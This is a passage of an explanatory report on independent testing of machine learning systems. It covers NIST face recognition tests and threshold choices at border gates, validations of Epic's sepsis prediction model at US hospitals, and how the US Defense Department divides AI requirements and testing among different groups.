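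A few of the errors may come from the oracle, in this case the identity labels, rather than the algorithm. In searches of 12 million mugshots, some pairs labelled as different people get very high similarity scores. Grother attributes these to twins or siblings and to labelling errors that put one person under two identities. When the label is wrong, the algorithm is right but the test counts a false match. Identical twins are a real limitation of the algorithm, and they make up about 0.7% of Americans.

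### Choosing the threshold at a border gate

Suppose 100,000 travellers a day pass through automatic gates that compare their faces with their passports. In Neurotechnology's results from March 2023, its algorithm had false non-match rates of 0.27% and 0.21% in two tests on visa and border photographs. The company describes the tests as differing only in the false match rate, but its page lists one in a million for both. The looser rate used below, 1 in 100,000, is therefore an assumption.

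The table assumes that ten impostors a day try to get through, each with someone else's passport. The published false match rates come from pairs of strangers of the same sex, but an impostor would look for the passport of someone who looks similar. The last row therefore assumes that the resemblance makes a false match 1,000 times as likely.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
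| False match rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| False non-match rate | 0.27% | 0.21% |
| Travellers wrongly refused per day | 270 | 210 |
| Impostors accepted per year, with a random passport | 0.004 | 0.04 |
| Impostors accepted per year, with a lookalike's passport | 4 | 37 |

The loose threshold refuses 60 fewer travellers a day. If an officer needs two minutes to check each refused traveller, that saves two hours of work a day. If impostors use random passports, the loose threshold lets through one extra impostor every 30 years and is clearly better. If they use lookalikes' passports, it lets through about 33 extra impostors a year.

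NIST can't choose the threshold, because it doesn't know how many impostors try to cross this border, what they do after they get in, or how long the queues are. The developer doesn't know either. The border agency should set the threshold, because it is the mission owner and answers for both the queues and the impostors. NIST also describes the threshold as a policy matter that depends on the application. An agency may set it to meet a security goal or to limit how many cases go to human reviewers.

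The camera can matter much more than the threshold. If the gates took pictures like those from the kiosk, the best algorithm would wrongly refuse about 3,340 travellers a day and the median one about 13,170, even with the looser false match rate.

### Differences between demographic groups

A single false match rate can hide large differences between groups of people. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that false positive rates varied between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates mostly varied by factors below 3.

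For its current one-to-many comparison, NIST searches a gallery of about 350,000 people from four regions of birth, which it uses as a proxy for ethnicity because it has no ethnicity data. In one NIST example, the false alarm rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women, and 19 times as high for West African women. These ratios depend partly on the size of each group in the gallery. It holds 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women, so a search for an East Asian woman has more chances to find a lookalike. If nearly all false alarms occur within a group, dividing each group's rate by its size changes the ratios to about 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women, which makes the two groups about equally badly off.

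NIST's *FRTE Demographics* (2025) attributes false positives mainly to similarity between faces. They occur even in pristine photographs, so better cameras would not remove the difference between groups. Uneven training data can also shift the scores for a group. Systems normally use one threshold for everybody because they cannot adjust it to the person in the picture. A threshold that gives a false positive rate of 1 in a million for one group could therefore give 1 in 20,000 for another.

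Differences in error rates across sex and race matter less in some uses. In a simulation of airport boarding, NIST found that the more accurate algorithms made so few errors that the variation between groups was insignificant. Nearly everyone at a boarding gate is in the gallery, and a gallery of one flight's passengers offers few chances for a false match. For passport gates, the agency could require every group to meet the false match limit. It would then have to raise the threshold until the worst group met the limit, which would increase wrongful refusals for everyone.

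### Testing the whole system with volunteers

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests complete systems in its Biometric Technology Rally, held at a facility in Maryland. Volunteers who have not used the equipment before walk up to a camera or scanner, as they would at an airport. DHS measures whether the system identifies them, how long that takes and whether they liked using the system. HSToday reports that the goal of the first Rally, in 2018, was to identify 99% of volunteers in under 20 seconds.

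A good algorithm can easily fail such a test, because it never receives a usable picture of some people. Suppose 1,000 volunteers take part, and combine two cameras with the best and the median algorithm from NIST's visa and border test:

| | Camera gets a usable picture of 970 people | Camera gets a usable picture of 995 people |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm that misses 0.14% | 96.9% identified | 99.4% identified |
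| Algorithm that misses 0.78% | 96.2% identified | 98.7% identified |

Only one of the four combinations reaches 99%. With the worse camera, even a perfect algorithm would reach only 97%. Replacing the median algorithm with the best one adds about six people, while switching to the better camera adds about 25.

At its 2022 Biometric Technology Rally, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 40 combinations of cameras and algorithms on people walking in groups. The best one identified 97% of them in less than two seconds per person, and the camera caused most of the errors, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally*. At the 2019 rally, four different algorithms identified everyone when they used pictures from the same capture system, according to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T Biometric Technology Rally results suggest face best for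 fast processing*.

Systems can also identify people accurately and still miss the other goals. Defense Daily reports that only seven of the 14 capture systems in 2019 met the goal of an average transaction under five seconds. Volunteers rated their satisfaction by pressing buttons on a kiosk afterwards. Five systems, all face cameras, met the goal of more than 95% satisfaction, and four more passed the 90% minimum. NIST's test involves no volunteers, so it would not have detected these failures.

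Later Rallies added criteria such as staffing, privacy and equal performance across demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *DHS biometric rally results show groups pose little challenge to effective matching*. One privacy measure is how often a camera photographs bystanders who have not agreed to take part. In 2022, 37 of the 40 combinations kept this rate below 1%, according to IAPP's *Tests of biometric image systems show promise during DHS 'tech rally'* (2023). Some combinations performed differently across demographic groups.

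The Rally has weaknesses that NIST's test does not. A thousand volunteers make only about 500,000 pairs of different people, too few to confirm a false match rate of one in a million. The 2019 results also listed systems under aliases, so a buyer could see that good systems existed but not identify them.

### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026, NIST extended its use of sequestered data beyond face recognition with the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). The first tests are for models that take a picture and a text prompt and answer in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three:

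| Test | Task area | Number of trials | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Controlling tiny semiconductor devices that trap single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Human genome | Checking variants in DNA data | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Public safety | Recognising emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

Mean squared error penalises one large mistake more than several small ones. A detection cost function combines misses and false alarms into a single number, usually with a separate weight for each. Choosing these weights is the same kind of decision as choosing the threshold at the border gate, so a fire service and a shopping centre might reasonably want different weights.

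Outside organisations can take part in two ways, according to NIST's road map (2026). Data providers contribute a task and a dataset that nobody else can access, and learn how leading models perform on it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same data. Participation is voluntary and open to anyone who accepts the rules, but in the early phases NIST will choose datasets by how easy they are to add and their likely impact. NIST tests models in the order they arrive and publishes the scores with a measure of uncertainty.

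The programme started with results from one model, an open-source example from autumn 2025, and the first of its four phases will add only a few tests and models. NIST hopes to eventually run hundreds of tests automatically, including some on sensitive but unclassified government data.

NIST chooses the photographs for its face recognition tests, a weakness that letting outsiders supply the data could fix. A hospital network could contribute its own scans and have several models tested on them without giving the scans to any vendor. The results would be less useful to other hospitals. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting performance on these tasks to carry over to new data and tasks, although some generalisation may become possible once there are many datasets.

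### What an independent laboratory does not know

For a buyer drawing up a shortlist, NIST's results are much better evidence than a vendor's own figures. NIST sells no face recognition software, and it publishes each developer's results under the developer's name. Few buyers could collect a million border photographs themselves or persuade hundreds of developers to submit software for comparison.

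The test results are weaker evidence about the product the buyer will receive. The 2018 submissions to the one-to-many test were prototypes from research laboratories, and the version on sale may differ. If the vendor supplies the tested library, a buyer could copy NIST's first step by running it and the delivered software on the same few images and checking that the scores are identical.

NIST also cannot test how people will use a match. In police investigations, the software often has no threshold and returns the most similar faces for a person to review. It therefore returns candidates even if the culprit is not in the gallery, and a very good algorithm will find innocent people who look very much like the culprit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US by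 March 2026, mostly of Black people, that involved a mistaken match. It attributes such harms partly to the algorithms' errors and partly to how people use the systems. In one case, the police searched with a grainy photograph. A requirement for police use therefore has to cover the quality of the photograph and the other evidence officers need before an arrest, as well as the algorithm's error rate.

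The agency can measure wrongful refusals at the border gate better than NIST can, because it has the actual cameras, light and travellers. If 100,000 genuine travellers use the gates in a day, and officers check everyone refused and find that 270 were genuine, the false non-match rate is between about 0.24% and 0.30%. False matches are much harder to measure, because an impostor who gets through looks like any other successful traveller. The agency could compare travellers' pictures with other people's passports, but only if the law lets it keep the pictures. Otherwise it has to rely on NIST's false match rate, and allow for lookalikes and for the groups in which false matches are more common.

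## Hospitals testing a purchased sepsis model

A hospital that buys a prediction model is in much the same position as the border agency, because it has the real patients and records that an outside laboratory lacks. Yet hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone published an independent test of it.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of the patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. The model, made by the medical records company Epic Systems, uses vital signs, laboratory results and other data from a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

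### Widespread use before independent tests

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and released it in 2018. By 2021, 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The model came with the record software and federal regulation was loose, so a hospital could switch it on without a trial like IDx-DR's, which had thresholds set in advance.

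Customers could see more of the model than outsiders could. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators had the full formula and its inputs, and that a customer website gave accuracy figures. Researchers at the University of Michigan objected that such performance documents are confidential and have not been peer reviewed. The formula was a logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of the inputs, so a hospital could have noticed that the inputs included antibiotics, which turned out to matter. But a hospital could not tell from the formula alone how often the model would be right about its own patients.

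### The test at Michigan Medicine

Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, had a licence for the model, and Karandeep Singh chaired a committee that oversees machine learning there. In 2021, Singh and colleagues published what they described as the model's first independent validation. They used the records of 27,697 adults with 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

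The researchers counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ damage within six hours of each other. They used the hospital's own alert threshold, a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
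| Score reached 6 | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| Score stayed below 6 | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients (6,971 / 843) to find one with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* puts this number at 15 for a system that alerts once per patient. That figure is hard to reconcile with the table, because staff who picked patients at random would also find one case in 15.

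Doctors were already treating many of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged. The researchers found that 183 of them had not received antibiotics by three hours after onset. Fierce Healthcare reports this as 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed, but it is 7% of all 2,552 sepsis cases. Of the 1,709 cases the model missed, 60% received timely antibiotics and about 680 did not. The model therefore flagged 183 of the roughly 860 patients who did not receive timely antibiotics, or 21%.

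That is better than 7%, but staff would have to examine 38 flagged patients to find one whose treatment was late. Over the study period, the model would have flagged about 22 patients a day, and about four of those flagged each week would have been treated late.

### The area under the curve

Sensitivity and positive predictive value both depend on the threshold. To judge the scores without choosing a threshold, the researchers used the area under the curve (AUC), as in the credit study. The tester plots the share of sepsis patients flagged against the share of other patients flagged at every possible threshold. The area under the resulting curve is 1 if the scores separate the two groups perfectly and about 0.5 if they are random.

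Hospitals can also calculate the AUC by comparing each patient who has sepsis with each patient who doesn't. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three without it score 7, 3 and 2. The sepsis patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

At Michigan Medicine the AUC was 0.63, while Epic's own documents and other results reported with its customers gave 0.76 to 0.83.

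People often mistake the AUC for the share of patients a model identifies correctly. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), a press release about a later study, presents an AUC of 0.87 as meaning that the model could "correctly identify a high-risk patient 87% of the time". In that analysis, the model flagged 79% of the sepsis cases, and 84% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

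### The dispute with Epic

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital must do before using the model. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company considered a threshold of 6 suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and recommended a higher one for ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but reduced sensitivity to below 33%. It could not have changed the AUC, which covers all thresholds.

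The definition of sepsis explains more of the disagreement. Epic trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that billing practices vary and that clinicians miss some cases. A model trained this way learns to predict which cases clinicians will recognise as sepsis, and when. Cull and colleagues, who also used diagnosis codes, later measured an AUC of 0.83 at another health system. Each side's figures could therefore be correct under its own definition. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who accepts that Epic's analysis is not wrong, but considers billing codes too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

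The result also depends on how soon sepsis must follow an alert for the alert to count as correct. The table includes sepsis that develops days later, but a nurse needs to know about the next few hours. If staff re-examined patients every time the score passed the threshold, and counted only sepsis that began within four hours, they would need 109 examinations to find one case. MedCity News (2021) quotes a description of "moral distress" among nurses, who wondered at each warning whether they were failing the patient.

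Epic pointed to evidence that patients benefited. In a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina, use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths, though other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. A randomised study of 598 emergency patients is stronger evidence. According to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*, the 285 patients whose providers saw the alerts got antibiotics sooner than the 313 whose alerts were silenced. An inaccurate model can still help if it prompts staff to act, but results from a single emergency department may not hold elsewhere.

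### Predictions made after treatment has begun

Suppose a patient's score is 3 all morning. At noon a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics. Those orders raise the score to 8, and at one o'clock the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A test that counts every score before one o'clock would record the 8 as a successful prediction, although the doctor had suspected sepsis before the score rose.

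*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It counted clinicians as having begun to act when they first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis cases, they did so before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

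| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before treatment, the model did no better than chance, partly because it had less data. A typical sepsis patient's record held 22 clinical orders when treatment began and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the effect of predicting earlier from the effect of relying on orders, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. More than half of the loss in Epic's model may therefore have come from predicting earlier, and the rest from relying on clinicians' orders.

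*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports Epic's reply that organisations with other workflows had published positive effects on patients. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (University of Michigan) reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) measured a sensitivity of 14.7% within six hours and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

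### The revised model

All of these results are for version 1. Epic released version 2 in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of logistic regression, and it replaces the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and organ damage. Each hospital also trains version 2 on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

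In a 2025 study of MetroHealth's emergency department in Cleveland, Currey and Tarabichi measured an AUC of 0.90 for version 2 and 0.77 for version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Version 2 was better everywhere. To compare the sites, they set each one's threshold so that the model caught 60% of the cases:

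| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital can't simply use another's threshold, since Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37 to reach the same sensitivity. A higher AUC also doesn't guarantee fewer unnecessary examinations. The model has a higher AUC at MetroHealth than at Oregon but a lower positive predictive value, because sepsis is rarer among MetroHealth's patients.

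The last row covers patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. Counting them as missed lowers sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. An early warning could hardly have helped patients that ill on arrival, but buyers should know that the 60% figure excludes them.

Version 2 also passed the test that version 1 had failed, with an AUC still at 0.80 to 0.90 when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. However, the hospitals were already using the alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the Sepsis-3 definition uses those orders to identify infection, so the alert can help cause a patient to be counted as a sepsis case, which the model then appears to have predicted. The rate of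 sepsis did not change after the switch to version 2, which suggests that this effect was small.

A silent test avoids the problem, because the model scores real patients but nobody treating them sees the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran one at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area, before deciding whether to use the model. They judged the same 198,494 encounters by Sepsis-3, by the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting (SEP-1) and by the CDC's surveillance definition:

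| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | CDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 5,832 | 2,366 | 3,881 |
| AUC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Flagged patients per case | 9 | 15 | 17 |

One official definition of sepsis counts more than twice as many cases as another, so a requirement for a sepsis model has to state which one it uses. None of the three definitions is a perfect oracle. Sepsis-3, for instance, counts only patients who eventually received cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out those whose sepsis nobody noticed, for whom a warning would be most valuable.

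Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not drop significantly when they counted only predictions made before treatment. That holds for blood cultures and antibiotics. But under Sepsis-3 the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they stopped counting at the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. (Another summary measure, which gives more weight to precision, improved.)

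Hospital test results have come much closer to Epic's own figures for version 2 than for version 1. Epic reported AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88 for version 2, and the Boston test found 0.89. Local training may explain the closer match. False alarms remain common, and at Mass General Brigham no threshold raised the positive predictive value above 50%. Neither 2026 study measured whether version 2 saves lives.

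### How many hospitals test their models

These evaluations come from large health systems with their own data scientists. ONC's *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a brief from the federal health IT office, reports that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Among those users, the shares that tested their models were:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
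| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most for bias | 44% | 57% |

A study by Nong and colleagues gives lower figures for 2023, with 61% of users testing for accuracy on their own data and 44% for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The two analyses appear to use the same survey, and the lower figures are close to the "all or most" rows, so they probably reflect a stricter way of counting.

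Even the stricter figures may overstate how much testing hospitals do. About half of the hospitals answered the 2024 survey, and they reported their own practices. A hospital could truthfully report testing a model after a check far less thorough than the one in Boston.

Hospitals with high profit margins, those in larger systems and those that build their own models were more likely to test models locally. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons others do not, including cost, a lack of technical staff, no financial incentive and a belief that testing is not required. So the hospitals least able to test a model are often those that buy one off the shelf.

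Small hospitals also have too few cases, which more money would not fix. The two smallest hospitals in the Boston study, both classed as critical access hospitals, had 102 Sepsis-3 cases between them in just under six months. If one of them had 50 cases and the model caught 30, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from 46% to 72%. The hospital could identify a disastrous model from that result, but could not tell a mediocre one from a good one. A test for bias would be even less precise, because it divides the same 50 cases by race or sex.

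### Shared laboratories and vendors' testing tools

Hospitals could share the work through an assurance laboratory, which tests a model on records from many places and publishes the results. The Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals and technology companies, proposed in 2024 to certify such laboratories. A laboratory would have more cases than a small hospital and could afford specialists. But if developers pay for the tests, a laboratory that fails many products may lose customers. Large academic hospitals have the data and staff to run a laboratory, but some also develop models and would be testing their competitors' products.

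Local training also makes version 2 harder to test, because each hospital has a different model. A laboratory could test Epic's training procedure, but not the model a particular hospital uses. The four-site study suggests a solution. Each health system ran the same analysis on its own records, and the researchers combined the results without moving any patient data. Small hospitals could join such a group if somebody else wrote the analysis code.

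The vendor could also write the testing software. In 2024, Epic released free software that helps hospitals compare a model's scores with what happened to their patients. This saves hospitals technical work, and Epic knows best where its record system stores each score and order. But a vendor has a conflict of interest in choosing the default settings, which include the definition of sepsis and the last score that counts. At Michigan Medicine, changing only the last score that counts moved the AUC from 0.87 to 0.47. A hospital that uses a vendor's tool should therefore have its own clinicians choose both settings before they see any results.

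## Who sets requirements and tests models in the US Defense Department

The US Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, divides the work of using and testing machine learning models among at least six groups. Some of these groups belong to different organisations, and the people who understand a mission may never meet the people who train the model for it. In a large hospital, by contrast, the clinicians who use a sepsis model and the data scientists who can test it work for the same employer.

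The department has many uses of AI to test. Officials counted 378 in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the officials thought the true number was probably higher. One of the best-known uses is Maven, a project begun in 2017 that finds objects in images and video so that analysts know where to look.

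### What each group knows, sees and gains

| Group | What it knows | What it can see of the model | What it gains from a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational unit | The mission, the surroundings and the cost of each mistake | The outputs, usually only after delivery | A tool it wants, at its own risk if the tool fails |
| Requirements writers | The needs of many units | Usually nothing, because they write before the model exists | Proof that they asked for something achievable |
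| Programme office | The budget, schedule and contract | What the contract provides | A programme that stays on schedule |
| Contractor | How it built the model, and from which data | Everything | Payment and further orders |
| Developmental testers | How to design a test and measure performance | What the contract provides | Little directly, but they may depend on the programme office for access |
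| Operational testers | How equipment holds up when ordinary troops use it | Mostly the behaviour of the finished system | Little directly, but some belong to the service that wants the system |

Developmental testers examine a system while the contractor is building it, to learn what it can do and whether it meets its specification. Operational testers then have ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. The military services have their own operational test organisations. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the design of their test plans and reports shortfalls to Congress, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*.

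The contractor has the most access to the model and the most to gain if it passes testing. The unit wants the tool soon, but its own people suffer if the tool fails.

### The 2024 guidance of the Chief Digital and AI Office

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the department's adoption of AI. The department renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on 18 November 2026, according to an announcement reprinted by Soldier Systems (2026). The office's 2024 testing guidance covers four areas: the model by itself, the larger system that contains it, the people who work with it, and all of these together in realistic operations.

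A vehicle detector for drone video could do well in one of these areas and badly in another. It might find nearly every vehicle on stored video but miss many once the drone compresses its video for transmission. It might run without problems within the system but flag so many harmless objects that analysts ignore it. A detector that helps rested analysts in an office may be of little use to a tired crew working in a tent at night.

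The guidance's measures for the model by itself include correctness, latency, robustness and interpretability, which is close to explainability. For example, a tester could add haze or camera shake to the video to check the vehicle detector's robustness. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a checklist for organisations, covers whether the chosen metrics suit both the task and the operational context. The people responsible for each mission still have to choose the thresholds.

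The guidance also compares black-box and white-box tests. A military buyer's choice between them depends partly on whether the contract gives access to the model's internals.

CDAO also wants subject experts, such as experienced imagery analysts, to judge whether the data are representative. A data scientist can check that a collection has as many night flights as day flights, but probably wouldn't notice that it has no trucks parked in barns.

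The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out that many military systems must work in very rare events, for which a representative dataset may be counterproductive. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a missile launcher, a representative test set of 1,000 vehicles will contain about one launcher. The experts therefore also have to decide which rare cases the test set needs more of.

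### Testable requirements and access to the contractor's data

The guidebook, which the department published in February 2025 for government test teams, extends the testers' traditional role in writing requirements. Testers have long checked that a requirement is testable in principle, and for AI they should also check that a workable test programme is possible. A requirement to find 99.9% of missile launchers is testable in principle, but showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets it takes 2,995 independent sightings without a miss. Testers who join the project early can point this out before anyone signs a contract.

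Early tests should also cover worst-case performance, as well as the average. In physical equipment, typical and worst-case behaviour tend to be related in familiar ways, but the guidebook warns that improving a learned model's average performance can make its worst cases worse. A model whose worst cases had deteriorated in this way could still meet a requirement that sets only an average.

The contract determines how much government testers can see. They may want the training data, a record of how the contractor separated training data from test data, and diagnostic information from inside the model. Contractors may be reluctant to share these, especially synthetic training data, which they may regard as valuable intellectual property. Testing takes longer without this information. The guidebook suggests asking for bids with different levels of sharing. For example, if a contractor wants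 $500,000 more to share its training data, and having the data saves the government $800,000 in test flights, the data are worth buying.

Negotiating such terms is hard even for experienced buyers. Maven officials held a two-day meeting of legal, programme and contracting staff to work out the intellectual property wording, and still felt they needed more training, according to k4i's *Six Ways Federal Agencies Keep Getting AI Procurement Wrong*, a summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026).

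The guidebook recommends "visibility" into models, meaning access to information about how they reach their outputs. It recommends this because testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so a model may pass by luck or for the wrong reasons. Suppose a detector has learned to look for roads because nearly all the trucks in its training data were on roads. It will pass a test with the same kind of video and then miss trucks in fields. A tool that highlights the influential parts of each image could reveal the fault. A black-box test could too, but only if the testers thought to include trucks in fields.

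The guidebook describes explanation methods including LIME and Shapley values. These gave uneven results on credit models, so testers should check that an explanation is faithful to the model before relying on it. The guidebook also favours leaving diagnostic tools in the fielded system, even though they add weight and use power. Every retraining changes a model's performance, and developers generally can't predict by how much.

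### From a unit's need to a verdict on a vehicle detector

Suppose an Army reconnaissance unit watches a border area with drones. Its analysts look at live video for hours, get tired and miss vehicles, so the unit asks for software that marks vehicles on the screen.

The unit describes its drones, how high they fly, the terrain and how the enemy hides vehicles. It also measures a baseline from recorded flights, in which its analysts find 80% of vehicles in the open and 60% of those partly hidden by trees or camouflage nets. A missed vehicle can lead to an ambush, while a false mark wastes about ten seconds of an analyst's time.

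The requirements writers compare this with the needs of other units and draft four limits:

- The software marks at least 90% of vehicles in the open, by day and by night.
- It marks at least 75% of partly hidden vehicles.
- It makes at most six false marks per hour of video.
- On the unit's own laptops, 99 in 100 marks appear within two seconds of the vehicle coming into view.

Developmental testers then look for gaps in the draft. They ask whether a burnt-out truck counts as a vehicle and how much of a vehicle can be covered before it is "hidden". They propose that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval reach each minimum for finding vehicles, and the unit agrees. They also check that the Army can spare enough vehicles and flying hours for the test.

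The programme office turns these decisions into a contract. The contractor must deliver each version as a program that runs on government computers without a network connection. The government tests each version on video that the contractor never sees, and accepts it only if it meets every limit. The contractor must also describe its training data, leave its diagnostic tools in place and submit every retrained version for a new test. If a version fails, the government tells the contractor how that version scored in each condition.

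The contractor trains the model and tests dozens of versions on its own data while the government's developmental testers collect the sequestered data. Drone crews film training grounds where soldiers have parked vehicles at recorded positions, so the testers have a reliable record of the correct answers. For video of the border area, two analysts label each recording separately and a third settles any differences. Analysts from the unit then watch a sample and notice that all the hidden vehicles are under summer leaves, so the testers add winter flights.

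When the contractor delivers its model, the testers run it on 1,000 vehicles. They count each vehicle once, however many frames it appears in:

| Condition | Vehicles | Marked | 95% interval | Minimum | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground, day | 400 | 380 (95%) | 92.4% to 96.7% | 90% | Pass |
| Open ground, night | 400 | 372 (93%) | 90.1% to 95.1% | 90% | Pass |
| Partly hidden | 200 | 156 (78%) | 71.8% to 83.2% | 75% | Fail |

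The model found 90.8% of all the vehicles, so a report that gave only the total would not have shown the failure. The score for hidden vehicles is above the 75% minimum, but the interval extends below it. The programme office can send the model back to the contractor or pay for more flights, since 1,000 hidden vehicles would be enough for a pass if the model kept finding 78% of them. The unit can also choose to take the model now, because even 72% is better than its analysts' 60%. That decision belongs to the unit because the missed vehicles would affect it directly, and the requirements writers should record the reason for any change to the minimum.

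Suppose the contractor improves the model and it passes a new test, with 4.2 false marks per hour. Operational testers then give it to the unit for two weeks of ordinary flights. On a quiet stretch of the border, where about one vehicle passes each hour, roughly four in five marks are false. After two nights, the analysts stop checking the marks. The software has met its specification but not the unit's need, which the developmental testers could not have discovered from stored video. The operational testers report the problem, and the unit asks for a setting that shows fewer marks in quiet areas. The contractor adds it, and the developmental testers check how many more vehicles the software misses at that setting.

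### Cuts to the operational test office

The department has fewer people for this work than it did in early 2025. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law and to cut its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had 89 authorised civilian positions that month, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 positions, 106 of them filled, but also reports a cut to 30.

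The recovery was uneven, with cyber assessment back to nine of its ten positions and land warfare at five of 19. The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight dropped from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO attributes the drop to several factors, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it. Even with fewer programmes, each position now covers about 3.8 on average, up from 3.0 before the cuts.

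Robert Behler, who led DOT&E during the first Trump administration, said the cuts would prevent the office from meeting its obligations to Congress, according to CBS News. But DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the office's evaluations that year as timely, rigorous and independent. In June 2026, DOT&E was analysing its workforce and workload in response to a congressional inquiry, according to GAO (2026).

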